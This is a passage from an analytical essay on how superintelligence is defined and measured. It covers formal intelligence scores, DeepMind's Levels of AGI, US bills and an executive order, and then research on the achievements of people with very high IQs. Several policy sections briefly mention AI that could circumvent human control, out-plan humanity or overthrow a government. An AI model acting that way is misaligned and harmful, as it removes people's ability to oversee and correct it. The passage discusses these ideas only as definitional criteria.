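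### The weight of simple environments

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, the score might measure the wrong thing. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the score depends almost entirely on simple environments. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. An environment with a complexity of 3 bits has 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of one with a complexity of 103 bits.

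This matters for superintelligence because the abilities people worry about or hope for, such as running a company or designing a drug, are used in very complicated environments. Two agents could perform very differently in those environments and still have almost the same score. Legg and Hutter were also unsure how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they wondered whether people might score no higher than some machine-learning algorithms. If so, scoring far above humans would not be a demanding standard.

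The objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because a simple environment is not necessarily an easy one. Legg and Hutter described a very complicated environment that is easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Conversely, a short program can state the rules of arithmetic and reward an agent for proving theorems, including some that no living mathematician could prove. Good performance in simple environments could therefore require great ability, though of an abstract kind.

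Alexander suggested comparing agents by a vote instead of a weighted sum. Each environment counts as one vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it, so simple environments have no built-in advantage. With a finite number of voters, Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet a few reasonable conditions unless one voter decides everything. With infinitely many voters, other rules are possible, but they rely on mathematical objects called free ultrafilters. Mathematicians have proved that these exist but that nobody can give an explicit example. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, so the ranking still depends on an arbitrary choice.

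### Attempts to fix the choice

The obvious remedy is to find a natural reference machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find one by studying how easily universal machines can imitate one another, hoping to identify those that others imitate most easily. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because the stable set of probabilities he was looking for does not exist.

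Allowing only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose the standard and a dogmatic prior can still pass the test. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of only seven bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the favoured policy, but a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) concludes from such results that any class of machines suited to learning from experience must exclude some ways of weighting environments, which narrows the choice of machine but doesn't settle it.

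Hutter and Peter Sunehag took a more practical approach. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), they began with one machine and built better ones from it, meaning machines on which useful programs are short. This is a reasonable way to choose a machine, but which programs are useful depends on what somebody wants done, and Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid such judgements.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, openly accepts the human element and uses a language model as the reference machine. To continue the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, a bare Turing machine would need a long program containing a good deal of geography, while a language model needs only a phrase such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of an item is the number of bits the model needs to encode such a phrase, given the part of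 the series already shown, plus the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to work out the answer, for the phrase that makes this total smallest. Counting the steps avoids the most serious part of the computability problem. Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the effort of a systematic search for the solution.

This yields a test that people can run. Hernández-Orallo used a small 14-billion-parameter model to check items, then gave the items to twelve language models. Harder items had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities had a correlation of 0.76 with Epoch AI's index. The certified items beyond the strongest tested model's reach spanned a range of about 190 bits. People can therefore write questions and estimate how hard they are before any person or machine can answer them.

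The test has limits as a measure of superintelligence. Every item is a series to continue, and a machine that excelled at these might be poor at planning or persuasion. Legg and Hutter had similarly objected that an earlier version tests only a passive observer, who never has to act. The reference machine also ties difficulty to human language and culture, which is sensible for our purposes but not neutral.

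Another remedy is to replace the infinite sum with a finite set of weighted tasks, as *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) does in its study of how much energy intelligence requires. This makes the score computable, but it brings back the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised of how to choose the tasks and weights.

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, now claim less for the score. They say they use it as formal support for the idea of a continuum of intelligence, with AIXI at its upper end, rather than literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the class to tasks of current or future human interest, but warn that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. They also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours, and that the choice of reference machine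 may cause problems in practice as well as in theory.

This modest use is easier to defend than the original one. A rough guide doesn't need exact scores, and a system that improves at more and more kinds of task will tend to rise on most sensible versions of the measure. But we can learn little about any machine someone might build from proofs about AIXI, because a real machine will have limited computing power and AIXI has no such limit. AIXI is also too complex to appear among its own hypotheses, so the basic theory describes an agent that cannot consider itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues report recent work that extends the theory to agents that can.

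### No free lunch

Some critics think mathematics rules out a general superintelligence. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorems, which show that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. An algorithm that does better than another on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences, and each opening pair of bits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. Whatever rule the program follows, it will be right in exactly four of the eight. If all sequences are equally likely, the past contains no information about the future, so a cleverer program predicts no better than any other.

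The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used this idea to argue that superintelligence can be defined but not built. He recognises that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he draws a broader principle from it, that adapting a brain or a network to one kind of problem makes it worse at others. He compares a superintelligence to an organism fitter than every existing species in that species' own habitat. Such an organism would have to outdo heat-loving microbes in hot vents and killer whales at hunting, and nothing could be built to do all that. In Hoel's view, intelligence is similar, so there will always be many specialised minds, and none will excel at everything.

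Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes all problems count equally, while their measure gives problems different weights. The real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible worlds either. It has patterns we can learn, such as objects staying where we leave them and the sun coming up each morning. A world drawn uniformly would almost certainly have no patterns to learn, and human intelligence would be as useless there as any other. If the theorem prevented machines from being generally better than people, it would also prevent people from being generally better than lizards.

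Hoel's broader principle needs a separate answer because trade-offs also exist in our world. Any machine has finite memory and time, and what it uses for one skill it can't use for another. But a system must give up some of one skill to improve another only if it is already making the best use of its resources. People may be a long way from that limit, and a machine can have far more memory and computing power than a brain. As with Kelly's similar prediction, a machine could lose to specialists and still beat people. Hoel later wrote that he expected human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still doubted that it would have the powers Bostrom described.

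However, the reply to the theorem also raises a problem for Legg and Hutter. If the uniform weighting is wrong because our world has patterns, then the right weighting depends on which patterns it has. A preference for simplicity captures some of this, but what counts as simple depends on the choice of machine. A dogmatic prior isn't uniform either, and it describes the world no better than a uniform one does.

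### Learning efficiency and optimisation power

Two other measures start from different ideas of intelligence. In a 2019 paper, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished intelligence from skill. Training data and built-in knowledge can improve a program's skill at chess, for example, without making it any better at learning something new. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from that experience.

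Chollet's definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, and it has the same weakness as the Legg-Hutter score because the result depends on the choice of programming language. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich 2024) examines the part of the definition that measures how hard it is to generalise from training to a new task. This difficulty is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution from what was learned in training, divided by the length of the shortest program that produces it from nothing. If these lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 1/100, close to the minimum. A less convenient programming language might add a million bits to both, which would make the difficulty 1,000,001/1,000,100, almost the maximum of 1.

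Gurevich grants that we could fix one carefully chosen language, but the lengths would still be uncomputable. He thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the formula, and Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), doesn't use it. In each of ARC's visual puzzles, the solver must infer a new rule from a few examples. Hernández-Orallo notes that ARC's designers set its difficulty by human performance and have had to redesign it as AI systems mastered successive versions.

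Defining superintelligence by learning efficiency could also exclude machines that most people would call superintelligent, whichever language the definition used. A machine might need a thousand lifetimes of practice to learn each skill, but get that practice in a week by running many copies at once. It could then outperform us at everything while learning less efficiently than a child.

In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system's optimisation power by how small a target it can hit in the space of possible outcomes. We rank all the outcomes by how much the system prefers them, find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and count how many times we would have to halve the space to get down to that share. The system has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power if one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, and 20 bits if about one in a million is. Yudkowsky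 distinguished this from intelligence, which he said also depends on using resources efficiently and working across many domains.

Bits of optimisation are not an absolute unit, because the number of bits depends on how we count the possible outcomes. If we describe a room only by its temperature in whole degrees, it has a few dozen possible states. If we instead describe it by the position of every molecule, the number of states is astronomical, and the share of them that match the thermostat's setting may be quite different. Bits also measure how rare a result is, not how valuable. The best of a million business plans may earn hardly more than the best of a thousand, although finding it takes about 10 more bits.

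This measure has another drawback when we ask whether intelligence brings power. Optimisation power is success at getting what one wants, so a system with more of it is more powerful by definition, which is the circularity MIRI warned about.

### Where superintelligence would begin

None of these measures sets a threshold for superintelligence. The Legg-Hutter scale has a maximum but no marked threshold below it. Genewein and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a continuum lets them discuss progress without an exact threshold. They describe superintelligence in words, by comparison with large groups of human experts. Hernández-Orallo's scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and its "supra-intelligence" region is the part that the tested models cannot yet reach. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency and Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits also don't specify an amount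 that would count as superintelligence.

We could set a threshold ourselves, such as twice the score of the best human. Nobody can calculate that number for the Legg-Hutter score, and it would change with the reference machine. We could find it on a computable test with a fixed list of tasks, but then the definition would depend mostly on which tasks were on the list, and "twice the score" would be meaningful only if the units of the score were meaningful.

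"More intelligent than a human" can be defined exactly, despite the objection that the phrase is meaningless. The definition requires a set of environments, a weight for each and a rule for combining the results, and it applies even to minds that are nothing like ours. But someone has to choose the weights by judging which worlds and goals matter, and then decide how large a lead is enough to count as superintelligence.

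## Do the definitions used by laboratories and governments tell us when a system qualifies?

A company that tracks its progress towards superintelligence, or a legislature that wants to ban it, needs to know whether a particular system counts. Most of the definitions they use follow Bostrom's in comparing machines with people, but they differ about which people the machine must outperform, at which tasks and by how much. The US government's current definition of "Super Intelligence" does not compare machines with people.

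### Levels of AGI

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed in *Position* (2023). They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. After reviewing nine definitions of AGI, they concluded that a good one should describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has put it to use. The scale rates how well a system does a task compared with people (performance) and how many kinds of task it does that well (generality).

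| Level | Performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers |
| 4. Exceptional | At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
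| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it performs that well on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", because it wrote short essays at the Competent level but did worse on most other tasks, including mathematics. A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is superhuman but narrow.

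This gives a checkable threshold for a single task such as chess, but not yet for superintelligence, because Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or say what share of them a system must master. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since we call people generally intelligent even though each of them fails at some tasks.

Morris and colleagues' two rules can also conflict. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. To show that it has, they may accept a pass on most of a benchmark, including tasks they added themselves, and assume that any remaining failures are too odd to matter. A system that miscounts coffee mugs could fail by the first rule and pass by the second. Morris and colleagues also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools.

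Google researchers returned to the problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition. The taxonomy helps in choosing tasks, but the paper's standard is matching people, which is the standard for AGI, not superintelligence.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as planning, memory and economic output. It combines the ratings in a weighted geometric mean, so one serious weakness lowers the total a lot. With equal weights, a system that scored 1 on nine axes and 0.01 on the tenth would get 0.63, while an ordinary average would give it 0.90. Numerical thresholds separate the levels up to full AGI. Superintelligence comes after that, and Chojecki describes it as being better than humans at any task. He proves that, under certain conditions, a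 system that improves itself fast enough will reach it. But someone still has to choose the axes, their weights and the performance that counts as 0 or 1 on each.

### Experts, years and technology

Morris and colleagues compare a machine with individual people. Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, set a much higher standard. They require a superintelligence to outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single task with the technology available in 2010. It must do so on virtually all tasks of human interest, and about ten times faster. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the machine would have to do better in about one year.

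The definition includes a date because people with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a machine that surpasses us today might not surpass our better-equipped successors. With good enough technology, people could even match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by choosing a level of technology from which they think the group couldn't build one in ten years.

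Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition without a date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would qualify if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of people. This definition may be much harder to meet, because people could use AI to amplify their own abilities and remain useful long after machines had surpassed people working without AI. They decided against it, partly because the name is misleading. Even if people could no longer contribute any thinking, someone would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

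Nobody can run the experiment that the 2010 definition describes. A weak substitute is to look at problems that stayed open throughout the 2010s. A machine that solves one has done something a whole research field did not manage with the technology of the time, but such fields rarely have tens of thousands of members, and the members don't coordinate their work on one problem. It is much easier to show that a system falls short. Genewein and colleagues count the best that the group could achieve by any means, including through its best member, so if one person beats the machine at a task, the group would too.

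Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, put comparisons of this kind into a general form in 2023. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. The tasks range from quick questions for a one-minute AGI to projects that take an expert a year for a one-year AGI. He extended the idea to groups by adding a number of people, *n*, and suggested that superintelligence roughly means beating all eight billion people working together for a year.

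That is 40,000 times as many person-years as 20,000 experts supply in a decade. It may still be a lower bar for work whose steps have to follow one another, because ten years may then be worth more than billions of extra people. Ngo's form has the advantage that anyone who uses it has to state both numbers, so two people who disagree about whether a system is superintelligent may find that they only had different numbers in mind. The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is still as vague as it was on the DeepMind scale.

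In January 2026, people who worry about an AI takeover circulated a proposal to use "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI that is vastly smarter than humanity as a whole and could out-plan it. "Superintelligence" alone could then also cover systems that are brilliant at some programming tasks but unreliable elsewhere. Critics pointed out that whether an AI can overwhelm us depends on our defences as well as its intelligence, so improving our defences could stop the same machine from qualifying.

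### Campaigns and bills

Policy writers tend to define superintelligence in a single phrase. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025, and more than 70,000 people have signed it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The call contains no definition, but an introductory paragraph describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), drops "significantly"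 and replaces "essentially all" with "most". A machine that was slightly better than everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet the looser version but fall far short of the stricter one. The difference hardly matters for a petition, whose signatories only have to agree on a direction, but it would matter a great deal in a criminal law.

Two bills in the US Congress contain definitions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. Their "artificial superintelligence" is an AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

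1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

A system that only matches people would count as AGI on most other definitions. The third condition concerns danger, and "potentially" and "plausibly" leave a lot of room for argument. However, the bill's penalties don't depend on the definition. Developers who trained a system with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to join a government testing programme or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition of superintelligence only affects what the programme has to study, which includes options for preventing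 or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation.

The definition would matter much more under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who violate it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

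Sanders and Casar have described their definition of superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. A good deal of existing AI might meet the summary's version, since current models match people at many kinds of work.

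Under both versions, a system also counts as superintelligent if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government, regardless of its other abilities. An AI that could design a devastating virus but was useless at everything else might therefore be a superintelligence under the bill, though it would be a narrow system on the DeepMind scale.

### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

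Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), that makes "Super Intelligence" the federal executive branch's term for AI. The week before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full, describes it as an attempt to improve AI's public image when 71 percent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter limits on the technology.

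Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but they don't have to change existing regulations or contracts. For now, the term means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. As Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains, that is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This definition would include a program that recommends films, although Trump's argument in the order's opening section was about today's most advanced systems, which he said do much more than imitate human intelligence and help Americans to achieve what was previously impossible.

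The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities in the opening section. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will become public, and that only Congress can change the statute. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, laws that now apply to AI could apply to different products. The deadline was 28 November 2026, and a week later the White House had apparently not published a proposal.

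The order imposes no duties on private companies and has no penalties, but Trump has gone further in public. In October he wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". The Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'* reports that on the day of the deadline he complained about a Fox News host who kept using the old term. He added, of the new term, that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory".

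The SEC regulates companies that sell shares to the public, so it has no obvious authority over television hosts. It could issue guidance to those companies and question the ones that don't follow it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably require a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained what the agency planned to do.

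### One system, different verdicts

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to a single hypothetical system. This system proves famous theorems, as AI systems did in 2026, but makes mistakes on simple questions about pictures, like those in *Humanity's First Exam*. It does most other desk work about as well as a typical skilled adult, and it could not overthrow a government.

| Definition | Superintelligence? | Reason |
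|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | No | It beats everyone at some mathematics, but not at most tasks |
| Expert groups with 2010 technology (Genewein and colleagues) | No | The group would win at most desk work, and one member could win on the pictures |
| Human obsolescence | No | It does better with a person to look at the pictures |
| Eight billion people for a year (Ngo) | No | Humanity would beat it at most tasks |
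| Overwhelming superintelligence | No | It could not out-plan humanity |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No | Many people beat it at many tasks |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Possibly | It matches people at most tasks, but must also work autonomously and be able to escape control |
| Sanders–Casar bill, summary | Yes | It matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders–Casar bill, press release | Unclear | It exceeds the average person in most fields, but not the typical skilled one |
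| Executive order | Yes | It makes predictions and recommendations |

Part of this variety is ordinary vagueness. Suppose the system improves until it beats every human at everything except questions about pictures. Whether it reaches Level 5 depends on a pass mark that Morris and colleagues didn't set, and whether it meets the Statement's definition depends on how many exceptions "essentially all" allows. Most useful words have borderline cases. No exact height makes a person tall, but a basketball centre is clearly tall and a toddler isn't. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not a superintelligence by any definition that compares machines with people across many tasks, and a machine that beat every group of experts at every task clearly would be.

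More precise thresholds would not remove every difference between these definitions. Even if Morris and colleagues set their pass mark at exactly 95 percent of an agreed list of tasks, a film recommender would still be "Super Intelligence" under the executive order and nowhere near Level 5. The order defines a type of technology, while the DeepMind scale measures performance relative to people. The alternative condition in the Sanders–Casar bill and the idea of overwhelming superintelligence both concern power over humanity, which also depends on how well people defend themselves. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, because their definitions refer to different properties.

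Borderline cases are the easier problem for lawmakers, who often settle them with an arbitrary line. A voting age of 18, for example, is clear and roughly serves its purpose, even though people don't suddenly acquire political judgement on their eighteenth birthday. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill is another such line. A developer can work out before training whether a system will cross it, but under a ban based on abilities, the developer may not know whether a system is banned until it exists.

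But computation is only a stand-in for ability, and the relation between them changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, matching a system trained with 10^26 operations would take only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, and the developer of the new system would be well below the threshold.

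## Do people with very high IQs achieve more?

We can define superintelligence without knowing how much a superintelligent system could do. Bostrom's argument also depends on more intelligence bringing more power, and so far our only long record of what extra intelligence brings comes from human lives. Psychologists have followed thousands of very bright children into middle age, and researchers in Sweden and Finland have linked men's military test scores to their later pay, jobs and patents. How far these findings apply to machines is a separate question.

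The returns to intelligence are how much more of a goal people achieve when their intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. They are hard to measure because bright children also tend to have better-educated parents, and their teachers often give them harder work. If these advantages help too, a simple comparison of high and low scorers exaggerates the effect of intelligence. Errors in the tests have the opposite effect, because they put some people in the wrong group and make the difference between the groups look smaller.

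### Terman's gifted children

In the early 1920s Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began looking for California's brightest schoolchildren to follow them through life. He chose 857 boys and 671 girls, about 11 years old on average. Their IQs averaged 150 and ranged from 135 to 200, according to *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of “High-Level Potentialities” (Highly Gifted) Children*.

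Many of them did well. About 27 percent of the men earned doctorates, when very few Americans had one. Only 4 percent of the women did, although they had passed the same test. In a similar study that began in the 1970s, the figures were 28 percent for men and 24 percent for women. Universities and employers had become more willing to accept women over those fifty years, while women's intelligence had not risen nearly enough to explain the change. A high IQ evidently helped people much less when they had few chances to use it.

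None of the children Terman selected won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he tested and rejected for scoring below his minimum IQ later did. William Shockley shared the physics prize in 1956, and Luis Alvarez won it in 1968. Articles such as Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* treat the two rejections as an embarrassment for IQ testing.

Terman's failure to select two future Nobel laureates is less embarrassing than it looks, because Nobel Prizes are rare. In *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists*, Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020) simulated his selection from 168,000 candidates. They concluded that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate, and that he could not practically have changed his method enough to include either of the two he missed.

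A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the children Terman chose were 20 times as likely as the other candidates to win a Nobel Prize. Because they made up less than 1 percent of the candidates, each future laureate would still have had only about a 16 percent chance of being among them, and Terman would have had about a 71 percent chance of missing both. The two rejections are therefore compatible with either a very strong effect of IQ or a weak one.

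The choice of test may also have mattered. Lubinski and Benbow, in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006), point out that Terman's test was highly verbal. They think a test of mathematical reasoning would have picked out both physicists as adolescents.

Gwern, an independent writer on statistics, makes a similar argument about Hunter College Elementary School, a New York school for gifted children. Its former pupils had good educations and incomes, but none of those studied reached the level of a Nobel Prize. Gwern attributes this partly to the rarity of such prizes and partly to regression to the mean. The school tested children when they were very young, and a very high score at that age usually reflects some luck or early development. If childhood and adult scores correlate at 0.7, for example, children who score 160 will average about 142 as adults.

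Terman also compared the most and least successful men in his group, and Nautilus emphasizes that their IQs were similar. But Terman had admitted nobody with an IQ below 135, so IQs in the group varied too little to explain much about who succeeded. To find out whether people with an IQ of 160 achieve more than people with an IQ of 140, researchers needed a test hard enough to distinguish the two groups and had to look at achievements that most bright people do not reach.

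### The top 1 percent and the top 1 in 10,000

The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it has followed more than 5,000 people. Very bright children get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, so those tests can't distinguish between them. Stanley instead gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance exam meant for people four or five years older. Few of them had studied algebra, so the mathematics section was more of a reasoning test for them than for the usual candidates.

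The SAT showed how widely ability varies within the top 1 percent. In IQ terms, this group runs from about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range of scores. SMPY's first group consisted of children in the top 1 percent on the SAT. Its third consisted of children in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age, who scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section.

*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski et al., 2014) reported on 1,650 people in the top 1 percent in mathematics. By about age 50, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies. Together they had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles, and held 681 patents.

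Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top*, followed 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability until they were about 38. Makel and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, did the same with 259 equally able people from a talent search at Duke University, to check that the first group was not unusual. Almost everyone in both groups had an estimated IQ of 160 or more.

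| | US population | Top 1 percent | Top 1 in 10,000, SMPY | Top 1 in 10,000, Duke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including law and medicine | about 2% | about 23% | 44% | 37% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | – | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research university | – | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

People in the two most selective groups were about 20 times as likely as other Americans to have a doctorate, and about 9 to 15 times as likely to have a patent. The figures for tenure are harder to compare because the top 1 percent had about ten more years to earn it. One person in the Duke group held 43 patents. Terence Tao, an SMPY participant, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at 31.

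Most of them had less remarkable careers. More than half had no doctorate, and at least 85 percent had no patent. Among the 225 people in the SMPY group who reported their incomes at about age 33, the median was $80,000 and the highest was $1.4 million. Even the older participants from the top 1 percent were not generally rich. In a 2015 blog post, one participant was surprised that the group's married men had a median salary of only $150,000, given how many doctors and chief executives the group included.

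Comparing groups chosen in different years has a weakness, since later generations may have stayed in education longer. Lubinski and Benbow therefore describe a comparison within SMPY's first two groups, between the quarter with the highest mathematics scores at age 12, who averaged 620, and the quarter with the lowest, who averaged 455. More than twenty years later, the top quarter had more doctorates, high incomes, patents and tenured posts at leading universities, although the bottom quarter had done far better than the general population.

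Getting into better courses does not fully explain the extra achievement. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, sorted 1,586 members of the top 1 percent by highest degree. Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

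Erik Hoel has objected that SMPY did more than observe these children. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams' *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that 95 percent of people in one sample had some form of academic acceleration, such as skipping a grade or taking advanced courses early. This is a serious problem for anyone who attributes the whole difference between them and the general population to IQ. It matters less for comparisons within the top 1 percent, where most people had access to similar help, but the highest scorers may still have received more of it.

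There is evidence that such help matters. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) describes a study of talented students. Those who had more science and mathematics opportunities before university later earned more scientific doctorates, patents and tenured posts, even after the researchers partly controlled for mathematical ability. But keen students seek out more opportunities, so motivation may explain part of this result.

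SMPY's directors also compared their most able group, chosen by a test at age 12, with doctoral students from leading American science and engineering departments. At about 35, similar shares of the two groups had academic posts at good universities, but 26.6 percent of the former doctoral students had patents, compared with 14.5 percent of the SMPY group. Some of the SMPY group had qualified through their verbal scores, and many had gone into law, medicine or the arts, where people seldom patent anything.

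What people achieved also depended on which of their abilities were strongest. SMPY gave 563 participants tests of spatial ability as well as the SAT, and by age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that the writers among them tended to have been stronger in verbal than spatial reasoning at 13, while those with patents tended to have been stronger in spatial reasoning. It seems that even among very bright people, one kind of ability does not readily substitute for another.

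### Job performance and range restriction

Most people never apply for a patent, so psychologists who study ordinary work usually rely on supervisors' ratings of job performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed decades of this research and estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. A correlation of 0 would mean that test scores and performance have no linear relationship, and 1 would mean that scores predict performance perfectly.

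Few individual studies had found a correlation that high. Reviewers had raised the figures to allow for unreliable ratings and for range restriction, the problem that made Terman's comparison of his most and least successful men so uninformative. If an employer hires only people with high scores, their scores will be close together, and the correlation between scores and ratings will be lower among them than among all applicants.

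Statisticians have a standard correction. Let *r* be the correlation among employees, and let *u* be the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. The correlation among applicants is then

*ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

If the correlation among employees is 0.25 and applicants' scores are one and a half times as spread out, the corrected correlation is 0.36. If applicants' scores are only 5 percent more spread out, it is 0.26. The correction therefore depends heavily on *u*, the ratio of the two spreads, which many studies did not report.

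Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that earlier reviewers had used values of *u* that were much too large. In most of the studies, researchers had tested people who were already in the job and had not been selected with that test, so their scores would have been nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. Earlier reviewers had estimated *u* from the minority of studies in which employers did select by test, then applied it to all the studies. With more cautious corrections, Sackett and colleagues put the correlation at 0.31. Some psychologists think Sackett's team corrected too little, but the team made a good case against the old method.

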